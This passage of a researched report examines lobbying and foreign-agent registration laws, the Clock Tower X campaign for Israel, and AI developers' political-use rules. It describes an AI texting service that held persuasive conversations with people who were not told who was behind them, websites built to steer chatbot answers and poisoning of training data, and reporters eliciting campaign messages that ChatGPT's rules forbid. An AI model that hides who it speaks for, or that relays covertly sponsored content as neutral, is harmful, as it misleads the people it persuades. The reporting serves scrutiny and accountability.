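3. Within 48 hours of starting to distribute material meant for two or more people, the firm files a copy.
4. When the contract or other details change, the firm files an amendment.
5. Every six months, the firm reports what it did, what it received and how it spent the money. The form, as in one that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) received from another contractor for Israel, also asks about clients gained or lost.

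The department publishes all this online, and whoever signs a filing swears under penalty of perjury that it is true. The material must also carry a conspicuous statement that names the agent and the foreign principal and refers readers to the department for more information. This label matters because few people who receive a leaflet will search a government database.

FARA exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and religious, academic, scientific and artistic work. It also exempts private, non-political activity in the course of genuine trade, so an American agency can advertise a Japanese car without registering. If the agency campaigned against a tariff on Japanese cars, it would need a different exemption, such as the one for work that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest.

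Those who lobby for foreign companies or individuals can claim an exemption from FARA by registering under the ordinary lobbying law. Under Justice Department regulations, the exemption does not apply when a foreign government or political party is the principal beneficiary of the work. The department applied that test to the Podesta Group's lobbying for Ukraine.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

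The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) covers paid lobbying of Congress and senior federal officials, whatever the client's nationality. People count as lobbyists for a client if they contact such officials more than once and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation. A consultant who works 100 hours for a client in that period and spends 15 of them on lobbying is therefore not a lobbyist under the Act. A lobbying firm also need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation that employs its own lobbyists need not register if its lobbying expenses for the quarter are $16,000 or less.

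Lobbyists must register within 45 days and then file quarterly reports listing the client, the issues, the institutions contacted and the rounded amount of money involved. They must also name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively takes part in planning or supervising the lobbying. This rule can reveal the members who run a coalition, but not those who only fund it.

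The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) does not require lobbyists to file contracts or copies of their material, or to label anything. It also does not cover appeals to the public. If a consultancy gets 100,000 people to write to their senators, the LDA does not count that as the consultancy contacting a senator.

### Registers in other countries

The UK's register of consultant lobbyists, which Parliament created in 2014, is much narrower. It covers VAT-registered businesses that personally contact ministers or permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) on behalf of paying clients. A consultant who speaks only to a minister's special adviser does not have to register, and neither do companies that lobby for themselves. Registrants name their clients every quarter but do not have to disclose their fees or what they lobbied about.

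A second British register, the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, has been in force since 1 July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign state other than Ireland to influence British politics must register the arrangement within 28 days. A stricter tier covers almost any activity in the UK directed by states that the government has singled out, starting with Russia and Iran. Under that tier, people must register the arrangement within ten days and before the activity begins.

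Under Britain's political tier, a public message needs registration only if it is not reasonably clear that it comes from the foreign state or was made at its direction. A properly labelled advertisement might therefore need no registration, whereas an agent under FARA has to register and also label the advertisement.

The EU's Transparency Register is based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The institutions cannot compel lobbyists to register, but they require registration for benefits such as meetings with commissioners and passes to the Parliament's buildings. The register covers communication campaigns aimed at EU policy. Registered consultancies must list their clients and the approximate revenue from each.

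Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, which began in December 2018, resembles FARA but leaves out private foreign clients. It covers lobbying, communication with the public and payments if their purpose is political influence on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political organisation, or a company or person closely tied to one. Canada's parliament passed the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024 and let the government decide when the registration duties would begin. The Act expressly covers social media messages.

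| Register | Whose work counts | Deadline | Label on messages | Some exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARA (US) | Agents of foreign governments, parties, companies and individuals | 10 days, and before starting | Required | Private trade; court work; LDA-registered lobbyists for private foreign clients |
| LDA (US) | Paid lobbyists of Congress and senior federal officials | 45 days | None | Small accounts; appeals to the public |
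| Consultant lobbyists (UK) | Firms that contact ministers or permanent secretaries for clients | Before lobbying | None | In-house lobbyists; contact with MPs and advisers |
| Foreign influence, political tier (UK) | People directed by any foreign state except Ireland | 28 days | None, but clear attribution can remove the need to register | Diplomats; lawyers; recognised news publishers |
| Transparency Register (EU) | Anyone seeking to influence the EU institutions | Before access that depends on it | None | Embassies; legal advice in proceedings |
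| Foreign influence (Australia) | People acting for foreign governments, political organisations and those tied to them | 14 days | Required | Diplomats; legal work; humanitarian aid |
| Foreign influence (Canada) | People with arrangements with foreign states and bodies linked to them | 14 days | None | Diplomats; employees acting openly for a foreign state |

The invented quarry campaign would not appear in any of these registers, because the quarry's owners are not foreign and the campaign targets a town council through letters to a newspaper. Some American states and cities have lobbying registers that might cover it, but a KYC rule modelled on the national laws would miss much ordinary domestic deception.

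### What Clock Tower X disclosed

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and, according to Responsible Statecraft, hired Cambridge Analytica for the 2016 campaign. He registered the company on 18 September 2025. Israel's foreign ministry was the client, but the contract was with Havas Media, an international advertising company working for the ministry through the Israeli government's advertising agency.

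FARA registration revealed Israel's role despite this chain of intermediaries. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the foreign principal as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH", so anyone who looks up the company sees both names. Manafort had feared that FARA would lead to this kind of disclosure in the Ukrainian case.

In *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, Shaw (2025) reports that Clock Tower X's contract also required at least 100 videos, graphics and other items a month, plus 5,000 variants. Clock Tower X would tailor 80 percent of them to young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. It promised 50 million paid views a month at an average price below $2 per thousand. At that price, the minimum audience would cost less than $100,000 a month, a small part of the $1.5 million a month that Havas was to pay.

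In one clause, the company promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning it would publish pages in the hope that chatbots would use them to answer questions about Israel. It set up at least 11 websites, including Allyvia, on the benefits of the alliance for Americans, and Fact Signal, which presents itself as a fact-checker.

Press reports give very different values for the contract because the company reported new amounts as the work grew:

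| Filing | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | Four monthly payments of $1.5 million |
| 26 December 2025 | $9 million | The enlarged contract |
| May 2026 | More than $15 million | Money already received |
| 7 June 2026 | $31.5 million | Seven payments of $4.5 million scheduled for April to October 2026 |

The December figure comes from Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and the May figure from The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026). Several news stories give a total of $46.5 million, which is the sum of the last two rows. But a payment schedule does not prove that Havas paid, and the sum may count some money twice, because the amount received by May could include any of the April or May instalments.

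The May filing also listed subcontractors. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies, whose AI conducts personalised conversations by text message. A firm run by Mike Shields, a Republican strategist and longtime ally of Parscale, received just under $5 million. More than $500,000 paid for advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Of Clock Tower X's 18 team members, 14 worked for another of Shields's companies. In the fake-comment case, by contrast, investigators and journalists took years to establish who had hired whom.

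Parscale argues that he hid nothing, because the filings explicitly disclosed the entities and activities involved. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner for its article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims by Iran. His defence is largely sound for the websites. They look independent at first glance, but the newspaper found a statement on all 11 that Clock Tower X ran them on behalf of Israel.

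### What the filings left out

The defence is weaker for the text messages. On 7 January 2026, a mother in Alabama received a text from "John with Friends for Peace" asking for her views on Israel. The sender argued with her for three days and sent her a Clock Tower X video claiming that footage of suffering in Gaza was fabricated. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* documents dozens of similar messages from four phone numbers. The reporters could not find an organisation matching the sender's description.

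Most of the people contacted did not know who was writing to them, although in one conversation the sender acknowledged that Clock Tower X was supporting the campaign on behalf of Israel. The video had a label at the end, but anyone who never opened the video would not have seen it. A lawyer specialising in FARA told the reporters that, if Clock Tower X was behind the messages, the texts themselves needed a label.

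When asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, Parscale replied, "What do you define as a real organization?" Ynet, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, also quotes a SparkFire spokesperson as saying that human staff were involved throughout the conversations. Recipients could not tell how much of a conversation came from a person.

The filings came too late to help the first recipients. The texts began in November 2025, but the role of SparkFire, the subcontractor, became public only with the May 2026 filing, about six months later. The June filing covered payments for the previous two months, April and May. Even a prompt registration can leave little time for scrutiny. Starboard, a fundraising vendor for Trump, filed for a $500,000 "persuasion pilot" for Israel on 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections (Shaw, 2026, *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising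 Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*).

Agents can also describe their work vaguely. Clock Tower X's websites began publishing articles defending the war on Iran within days of the first American and Israeli strikes in February, according to *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for Israel* (Shaw, 2026). But in June, Clock Tower X still gave its purpose as a campaign against antisemitism, summed up its work as "Activities consistent with the registration" and labelled all seven monthly payments "Digital Advertising".

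The copies of published material fill part of this gap, because readers can compare what the company said it would do with what it published. It filed copies 38 times between 18 May and 2 August 2026. They do not always arrive quickly. Clock Tower X printed out one email about Iran on 23 April, and the department received it on 29 May, though the company may have filed another copy earlier.

Private conversations are harder to check. Filing a template would not show what an AI wrote to a particular person after learning about her family or her doubts. The forms also have no specific questions about how many people an agent contacted, where it got their phone numbers or which AI model it used. The contract required regular reports on public sentiment, from which Israel would presumably learn much more about the campaign's effect than outsiders can.

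### Whether the label survived in chatbot answers

The label on the websites carried over into only some chatbots' answers. In *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*, Drop Site News describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, one of the sites, as its top source. Reporters also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, while Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not.

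The second test was easier for a chatbot because the question named the site. Someone who asks about military aid has no reason to suspect that Allyvia is involved. To find the label, that person would have to check the sources, open the page and scroll to the bottom.

Other tests found no sign that the sites influenced chatbot answers, so there was nothing to label. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites, and Axios could not get ChatGPT to do so even by entering wording from one site. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) adds that Parscale's team reported success but would not publish data. The team had built an imitation AI platform to find out which pages a chatbot would pick, and concluded that it favoured factual, well-sourced and tightly organised text. These journalists tried only a few questions, and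 chatbot answers change from day to day, so their tests show that the label can get lost but not how often this happens.

A second contractor under Havas, the advertising firm Piro, ran the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles in under a month, with headlines such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Reporters ran three of them through AI-detection software, which classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports invoices for $1 million in the FARA filings. Piro registered, uploaded each article and put the disclosure at the foot of every page. According to CTech, Politico nevertheless found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute in answers about Gaza and antisemitism.

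A chatbot that searches the web can link to the labelled page, but a model usually cannot identify the source of a claim it learned in training. *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game AI for propaganda* reports that Clock Tower X's sites appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies training data to AI developers. That is a tiny number among billions of pages, and it does not show that any developer trained on the sites or that a model's answers changed. But if a model did learn the claims, the label would probably be permanently lost.

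Under FARA, Clock Tower X must label what it distributes, but a chatbot's operator does not have to pass the label on. Perplexity, which does not work for Israel, can therefore quote the page without the footer.

### Persuaders and their suppliers

All these laws place duties on those who do the persuading or arrange it, not on ordinary suppliers of tools. FARA's test for political activity depends on what a person believes or intends, and a developer whose model drafts text for millions of customers normally does not intend to influence anyone on behalf of one of them. Australia's scheme exempts businesses that merely carry other people's material in the ordinary course of trade, provided the material's origin is clear.

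The boundary is less certain for a company like SparkFire. It runs the conversations itself, so it looks much more like an agent than does a developer that only sells access to a model. An application builder could therefore come under FARA even if the model's developer did not.

This division made sense when the supplier was a printer who printed whatever text the customer brought in. A language model may write the text and choose the arguments, but these laws don't require its developer to ask whom a customer represents or to check that the customer has registered. The developer's name would appear in the FARA register only if the agent listed the developer's bill among its expenses.

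## Are registration rules obeyed and enforced?

American lobbyists who register mostly report what the law requires, while foreign agents who register have often filed late. Governments have rarely punished anyone for failing to register, and no one has a reliable count of how many people should have registered but didn't.

### FARA before 2017

American prosecutors used FARA actively at first. FARA.us lists 19 criminal cases from the Second World War era, against 61 people and organisations. In 1966 Congress narrowed the law's definition of an agent, and prosecutions then almost stopped. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016), the department brought seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, two in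 guilty pleas to other charges and two in dismissal. The department had not asked a court for a civil order since 1991.

Active registrations fell too, from 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014. FARA staff suspected that the decline was caused by the filing fees introduced in 1993 and by the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, which gave lobbyists for foreign companies another place to register. The auditors could not confirm either explanation. If the staff were right about the LDA, part of the decline came from lobbyists lawfully registering under that act instead.

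Those who did register often missed their deadlines. The auditors examined the files of 78 registrants, about 22 percent of the total:

| Duty | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Register within 10 days | 8 of 13 new registrants were late, by up to 343 days |
| Report every six months | 39 of 78 missed at least one deadline, and 8 of those had filed no reports for at least two years |
| Report new contracts within 10 days | 49 of 86 contracts were late, by 57 days on average |
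| File copies of material within 48 hours | 278 of 457 items were late |
| Label the material | 234 of 498 items had no label |

The auditors picked files that looked risky, so these rates are probably worse than average. The missing labels are the most serious failure, because they left the audience uninformed.

The audit also found a dispute inside the government about what FARA was for. FBI agents wanted to prosecute, and complained that the department's National Security Division, which must approve FARA charges, was slow and reluctant to do so. Officials there replied that the law's main aim was to get people registered, and that they approved charges when they could prove a wilful violation. The two sides also disagreed about which cases counted as FARA cases. FBI agents included cases under section 951, a separate law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney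 general. The division's officials called section 951 "espionage lite" because it usually deals with clandestine work such as gathering information. Journalists still confuse the two laws, which makes claims about FARA enforcement hard to check.

### The revival and its limits

The charges against Paul Manafort in October 2017 made Washington's lobbyists much more aware of the risk of ignoring FARA. NBC News counted 102 first-time registrations that year, about 50% more than in 2016. FARA.us lists ten criminal cases from 1988 to 2018, four of them in 2018. It lists another twelve resolved cases since 2019, including three under a related law that bars public officials from acting as foreign agents.

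One of the twelve involved an ordinary publicity campaign. Barry Bennett, a consultant, had registered under FARA as working for Qatar's embassy. He and a colleague, Douglas Watts, then set up a company called Yemen Watch. It spent $773,000 on social media posts, opinion articles, a documentary series and phone calls to Congress to damage the image of Saudi Arabia, Qatar's rival. Yemen Watch did not register, and Bennett left it out of his own filings. Anyone who looked him up would have found a lawful contract with Qatar and no trace of the campaign. In January 2024 the two men agreed to pay fines totalling $125,000, about a sixth of what the campaign cost, and prosecutors deferred the charges.

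Five of the twelve cases ended in clemency or dropped charges. Donald Trump pardoned his former fundraiser Elliott Broidy, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate FARA. Joe Biden pardoned Kaveh Afrasiabi, who was accused of working for Iran, as part of a prisoner swap. Prosecutors dropped their case against Bijan Rafiekian, which concerned a campaign for Turkey, after four years of litigation over whether the evidence supported the jury's verdict.

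The Justice Department's power to enforce registration through civil suits has also narrowed. In 2022 it sued the casino owner Steve Wynn to make him register for lobbying Trump in 2017 on behalf of China, which wanted the United States to send back a Chinese dissident. Wynn denied having been China's agent, and in June 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in his favour without deciding whether he had been. Following its own 1987 decision, the court held that the department cannot force people to register once their work for the principal has ended. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for up to five years afterwards, but they must prove that the agent broke the law wilfully. Under the Wynn ruling, a civil suit could not have forced the late registrations of Mercury and the Podesta Group.

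### The Bondi memo and what followed

In a memo issued on 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". In the memo, which FARA.us quotes, she also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. Read literally, the memo ruled out prosecuting most undisclosed lobbying and publicity.

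Prosecutors did not read it that way in most of the cases they had already begun:

| Defendant | Alleged work | Charged | Outcome since the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Cuellar, congressman | Influencing US policy for Azerbaijan | 2024 | FARA-related charges dropped because of the memo; later pardoned |
| Pras Michel, musician | Lobbying for a Malaysian financier and a Chinese official | Before 2023 conviction | 14 years in prison, November 2025 |
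| Linda Sun, New York state aide | Serving China's interests in office | 2024 | Mistrial, December 2025; prosecutors planned a retrial |
| David Rivera, former congressman | Lobbying for Venezuela | 2022 | Convicted May 2026; 10 years in prison |
| Sue Mi Terry, policy analyst | Advocacy for South Korea | 2024 | Prosecution deferred, 2026 |

Rivera's case was the closest to commercial lobbying. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Former U.S. Congressman and Lobbyist Convicted of Acting as Unregistered Agents* (2026), describes a $50 million contract between Rivera, his associate Esther Nuhfer and a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. Rivera and Nuhfer lobbied Marco Rubio, then a senator, and arranged meetings between American politicians and Venezuelan leaders, using code words in their text messages. PBS News' *Former GOP Rep. David Rivera sentenced to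 10 years* (2026) reported the sentence in October. Much of the sentence is due to money laundering, since a FARA violation alone carries at most five years.

Two law firms have drawn different conclusions from this record. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* cites the Rivera conviction and the Michel sentence as signs of active enforcement. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, from September 2026, calls criminal enforcement under both laws relatively quiet. The two accounts are compatible because prosecutors had brought the Rivera and Michel cases before the memo.

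New foreign-agent cases have followed, however. In April 2025 Dale Bendler, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty under the law on public officials to secretly doing lobbying and publicity work for foreign clients while he was a CIA contractor. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced section 951 charges in November 2026 over alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley company. On 1 December a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). That description could fit either section 951 or the Foreign Agents Registration Act. These cases do not show that prosecutors have gone back to charging private publicists who simply fail to register.

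The administration has also changed whom it investigates under FARA. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum told terrorism task forces to investigate non-governmental organisations, and Americans with close foreign ties, for FARA violations connected with support for domestic terrorism. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* suggests that the decision to drop the charges against Cuellar may reflect the administration's attitude to prosecuting elected officials as much as its attitude to FARA. A lobbyist could reasonably conclude that the risk of enforcement depends partly on the client's political connections.

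New regulations are still pending. The Justice Department asked for ideas in 2021 and published a draft in January 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*, early readers thought the draft would narrow the exemption for commercial work and add labelling duties. In August 2026, soon after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the department said it was considering a final rule with many, but not all, of the draft's proposals. Covington, another law firm, reports that the department expects the final rule to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use, and to clarify how to label digital media. The department has not set a publication date.

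### Lobbyists under the LDA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks lobbyists' reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO staff randomly sampled 101 of about 71,500 quarterly reports, interviewed the lobbyists and asked them for supporting documents. The staff also compared 160 reports on political donations with the federal database of campaign contributions.

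Most lobbyists could back up their reports. An estimated 94 percent of quarterly reports had documents supporting the income or expenses, and 80 percent had documents for every lobbyist named. An estimated 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed former government jobs, which was the worst result. About 7 percent of donation reports left out at least one donation. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered a question about the quarterly report, 85 found it very or somewhat easy to complete.

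Enforcement deals mainly with missing paperwork. When a lobbyist ignores a reminder to file, congressional officials refer the case to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. The office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and about 46 percent of these had ended with the lobbyist filing the missing report. It has one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals and lawyers it can call on as needed. GAO reports that enforcement actions have generally increased, but it counts emails and phone calls as enforcement actions. The US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025, although the law allows penalties of up to $200,000 per violation.

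GAO does not look for lobbyists who never registered, because Congress did not ask it to. Its compliance percentages therefore cover only those who did. If, for example, 100 firms should register, 60 do, and 54 of those file correctly, an audit of the register would find 90 percent compliance, but compliance among all 100 firms would be 54 percent.

### Britain and Australia

By design, the British register of consultant lobbyists leaves out much lobbying. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister, sent messages to ministers on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company. The registrar concluded in 2021 that he had not needed to register because he was Greensill's employee, not an outside consultant. Later that year the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, judged Britain's wider system of lobbying transparency unfit for purpose. Britain's newer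 register for foreign influence has too short a record to compare with FARA's.

Australia's foreign influence scheme has a broader scope but has captured little of the influence Parliament meant it to cover. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government created the scheme, told a parliamentary review that the register showed no organisations in Australia with links to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates support abroad, though he thought such organisations plainly existed. Officials had written to another former prime minister, Tony Abbott, about registering because he was due to speak at a conservative conference with an American co-host. In March 2024 the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security reported that the scheme had significant flaws and needed substantial reform.

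### Why people stay off the registers

Some people cannot tell whether the law applies to them. The Justice Department gives advice on request, but its answers depend on fine distinctions. In the opinions that Mayer Brown summarises, the department told the American subsidiary of a foreign state broadcaster to register, even though the company promised only non-political cultural and educational programmes for emigrants. The department did not require a film company to register, although its founder worked at an embassy and a foreign ambassador held a 20 percent stake, because the company promised to run as a business and not to promote a foreign government. A PR firm whose situation falls between these two cases might easily misjudge whether it has to register.

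FARA staff told the Inspector General's auditors that think tanks, campus groups and foreign media outlets generally said they acted independently, even when a foreign government paid them and they took positions that government favored. The staff could not test these claims properly because they had no power to demand documents. The Justice Department had asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999, without success.

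In 2016 the unit had only eight people to process filings, inspect registrants, give advice and search for missing agents. It inspected 87 registrants between 2008 and 2014, but in 11 cases the documents it asked for had still not appeared on the unit's website by January 2016. Even a firm order to register can go unenforced. In 2020 the unit told AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. FARA.us reported in November 2025 that 1,879 days had passed and that AJ+ had neither registered nor been sued.

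Criminal charges require proof of intent, which is easiest to get against people who already know the law, because a newcomer could more plausibly claim ignorance. Samuel Patten, a consultant who worked for Ukrainian interests, had registered under FARA for another client, and his plea agreement treated this as evidence that he knew he had to register.

The registers therefore underrepresent covert operators, because secrecy is part of what they sell, while openly hired lobbyists lose little by registering. Several prosecutors and FBI agents told the auditors that the wish to avoid FARA often came from the hired agent, who wanted to look independent, and that foreign principals tended not to care. The FARA Unit disagreed that principals didn't care. If the prosecutors and FBI agents are right, a rule that checks only the client would miss the hired agent, who has the stronger reason to hide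 the relationship.

### What registers still achieve

Registers also help in ways that a list of convictions does not show. Reporters could trace Clock Tower X's subcontractors because the company had filed their names. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, examined thousands of FARA documents covering four years and published many of the problems in 2014, two years before the government's own auditors did (*Justice Dept. Watchdog Confirms "Unacceptable" FARA Compliance*, 2016). Outsiders can do this work only when someone has filed, but a late or incomplete filing may be enough to start with.

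Registration rules also give prosecutors an offence that is sometimes easier to prove than the underlying scheme. Prosecutors first charged Pierre Girgis, a dual US-Egyptian citizen, under section 951, accusing him of tracking the Egyptian president's opponents, among other things. He eventually pleaded guilty to distributing material for Egypt without a FARA label, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. A false filing can also be an offence. Imaad Zuberi, a fundraiser who had lobbied for Sri Lanka, registered once he was under investigation but lied on the forms. He was sentenced to 12 years in prison for this and other crimes, and later received clemency. Such charges can still take years to argue, as they did in the Rafiekian case, which also involved an allegedly false filing.

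Fear of prosecution seems to encourage registration, but the evidence is weak. Registrations rose in 2017, when the Manafort case was in the news, but Washington also had a new administration that foreign governments wanted to influence. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, found that registrations held steady or increased in 2025, despite the Bondi memo. Established firms may keep filing because they have compliance staff and other clients to protect, and because a later administration could still charge them within five years of a violation.

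Registration has worked best when the agent has a written contract with a foreign government, which leaves little doubt that the law applies, and when an official asks about registration while the work is still going on. The FARA Unit sent only about 130 letters of inquiry in the ten years before the 2016 audit, and 38 recipients were found to be required to register and did so. This was a good result for little effort, but the unit wrote only to people it had already found, mostly through publications, websites and lobbying records.

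A second set of records also helps to reveal omissions. GAO compared donation reports with the campaign finance database and found 14 with omissions. All 14 lobbyists then amended their reports, one of them incompletely. GAO has no similar records for checking who else funds and directs a lobbyist's work. Four lobbyists in its sample said that other organisations were helping to do so, and one of the four had not disclosed this. GAO learned of that omission only because the lobbyist told its interviewers about the arrangement.

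## What do AI developers check about their customers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly describe their identity checks, but neither description mentions asking whom a customer is working for. The companies rely mainly on rules for using their models and on finding accounts that break those rules. AI developers could ask customers who else is involved, as GAO's interviewers asked lobbyists.

### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

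OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying with its products but lets campaigns use them for much of their office work. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page from 2026, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Scaled messaging is persuasion produced or sent in bulk, usually adapted to different recipients. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask themselves whether they are setting up a workflow that creates, adapts or automatically distributes such messages, but it doesn't say how many messages count as scaled.

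| A campaign may | A campaign may not |
|---|---|
| Draft a speech or script that a person will deliver | Generate emails, texts or robocalls to voters |
| Brainstorm slogans for someone to use | Generate posts, comments or personalised advertisements |
| Summarise polls and analyse campaign data | Work out which voter should receive which message |
| Prepare internal memos and plan events | Run a chatbot that talks to voters |

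Under OpenAI's rules, a canvasser may read out a script that ChatGPT helped to write, but the campaign may not have ChatGPT turn the script into individual texts for 10,000 voters, even if a person checks every one. OpenAI wants these limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It also refuses to run political advertisements on its platform, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

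Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Washington Post that it made little sense to let ChatGPT help a campaign work out an early-education policy but not write a post about it. He has a point about single posts, which are hardly bulk persuasion. The restriction makes more sense for texts and chatbots, which let one campaign hold thousands of conversations at once.

The restrictions apply to every user, so a campaign cannot escape them by having a volunteer or an agency make the request, and OpenAI can apply them without knowing who a customer is. But its systems then have to recognise a forbidden request from the words alone, and they do this inconsistently. In the summer of 2026, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, but it refused when the reporters repeated the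 request around the start of September. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and refused the identical prompt later the same day.

Some of the customers were easy to identify. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which reprints much of the Post's article, counts 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. About 30 parties and political action committees also paid, and the Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Most of this money may have gone on permitted office work, but two candidates stated in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising. OpenAI could have found both by searching campaign finance records for its own name.

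The definition of campaigning covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures, so bulk messages about electricity prices or basic income fall outside it unless a public vote is involved. Some might count as lobbying, which OpenAI also bans, but the help page does not define the term. The quarry company's letters concern a council decision, so they fall outside the definition of campaigning too. OpenAI could still act against them for deception, since they are written in the names of residents who do not exist.

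### FiscalNote and the lobbying industry

OpenAI first publicly enforced its rules against a company from the influence industry in 2023. FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells policy data and software, runs VoterVoice, a platform that interest groups use to send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. That April, FiscalNote (2023) announced that it was building ChatGPT into the platform. In its original release, the company promised to bring AI to "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry", where it had more than a thousand customers.

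OpenAI told FiscalNote it could not advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. FiscalNote removed the wording about lobbying from its release, and an editor's note limited the use of ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". The company said it had removed the text for clarity and had never intended to break the rules.

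OpenAI did not object to the product itself, a feature called SmartCheck that used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails, for instance by assessing the subject line and the number of links. Getting supporters to email their representatives is a standard way to press a client's case, but it is not lobbying under American lobbying law. OpenAI had made a similar distinction, between software that improves an advocacy campaign and software marketed for lobbying.

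FiscalNote had drawn attention to itself with a press release, which a less open customer would not have issued. OpenAI told Semafor that it was also building a classifier to automatically flag requests for large volumes of text about campaigns or lobbying. A few months later, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and got one immediately. A classifier designed to detect large volumes might reasonably not flag one short message, but someone who wants a thousand can request them one at a time from several accounts.

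FiscalNote's PolicyNote service, which supplies information on legislation and regulation, appeared in OpenAI's app store in March 2026, according to MarTech Series' *FiscalNote Launches PolicyNote MCP in the OpenAI App Store* (2026). OpenAI has therefore not barred the company, which is consistent with a rule that restricts uses. Under that rule, a lobbyist may use ChatGPT to look up a bill but not to write to the legislators who will vote on it.

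### Anthropic's move from campaigning to deception

Anthropic once had a similar ban. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a May 2024 policy that prohibited all use of its model, Claude, for political campaigning and lobbying. In August 2025 the company announced a narrower rule. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reported that the rule would prohibit only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved targeting voters. The change took effect on 15 September, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. A candidate could then use Claude to write an honest leaflet, but not to choose which voters should receive it.

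A year later, Anthropic relaxed its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The company says it revises its policy every year in response to its models' growing abilities and customer feedback. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also cites misuse over the past year, when state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the rules were spread over several sections. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, combines them into one section on deceptive political and commercial campaigns.

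Several of the new provisions fit cases from the influence industry closely:

- Customers may not hide who is sponsoring content meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers. This covers the quarry company's letters, which none of the national lobbying and foreign-agent registers would catch.
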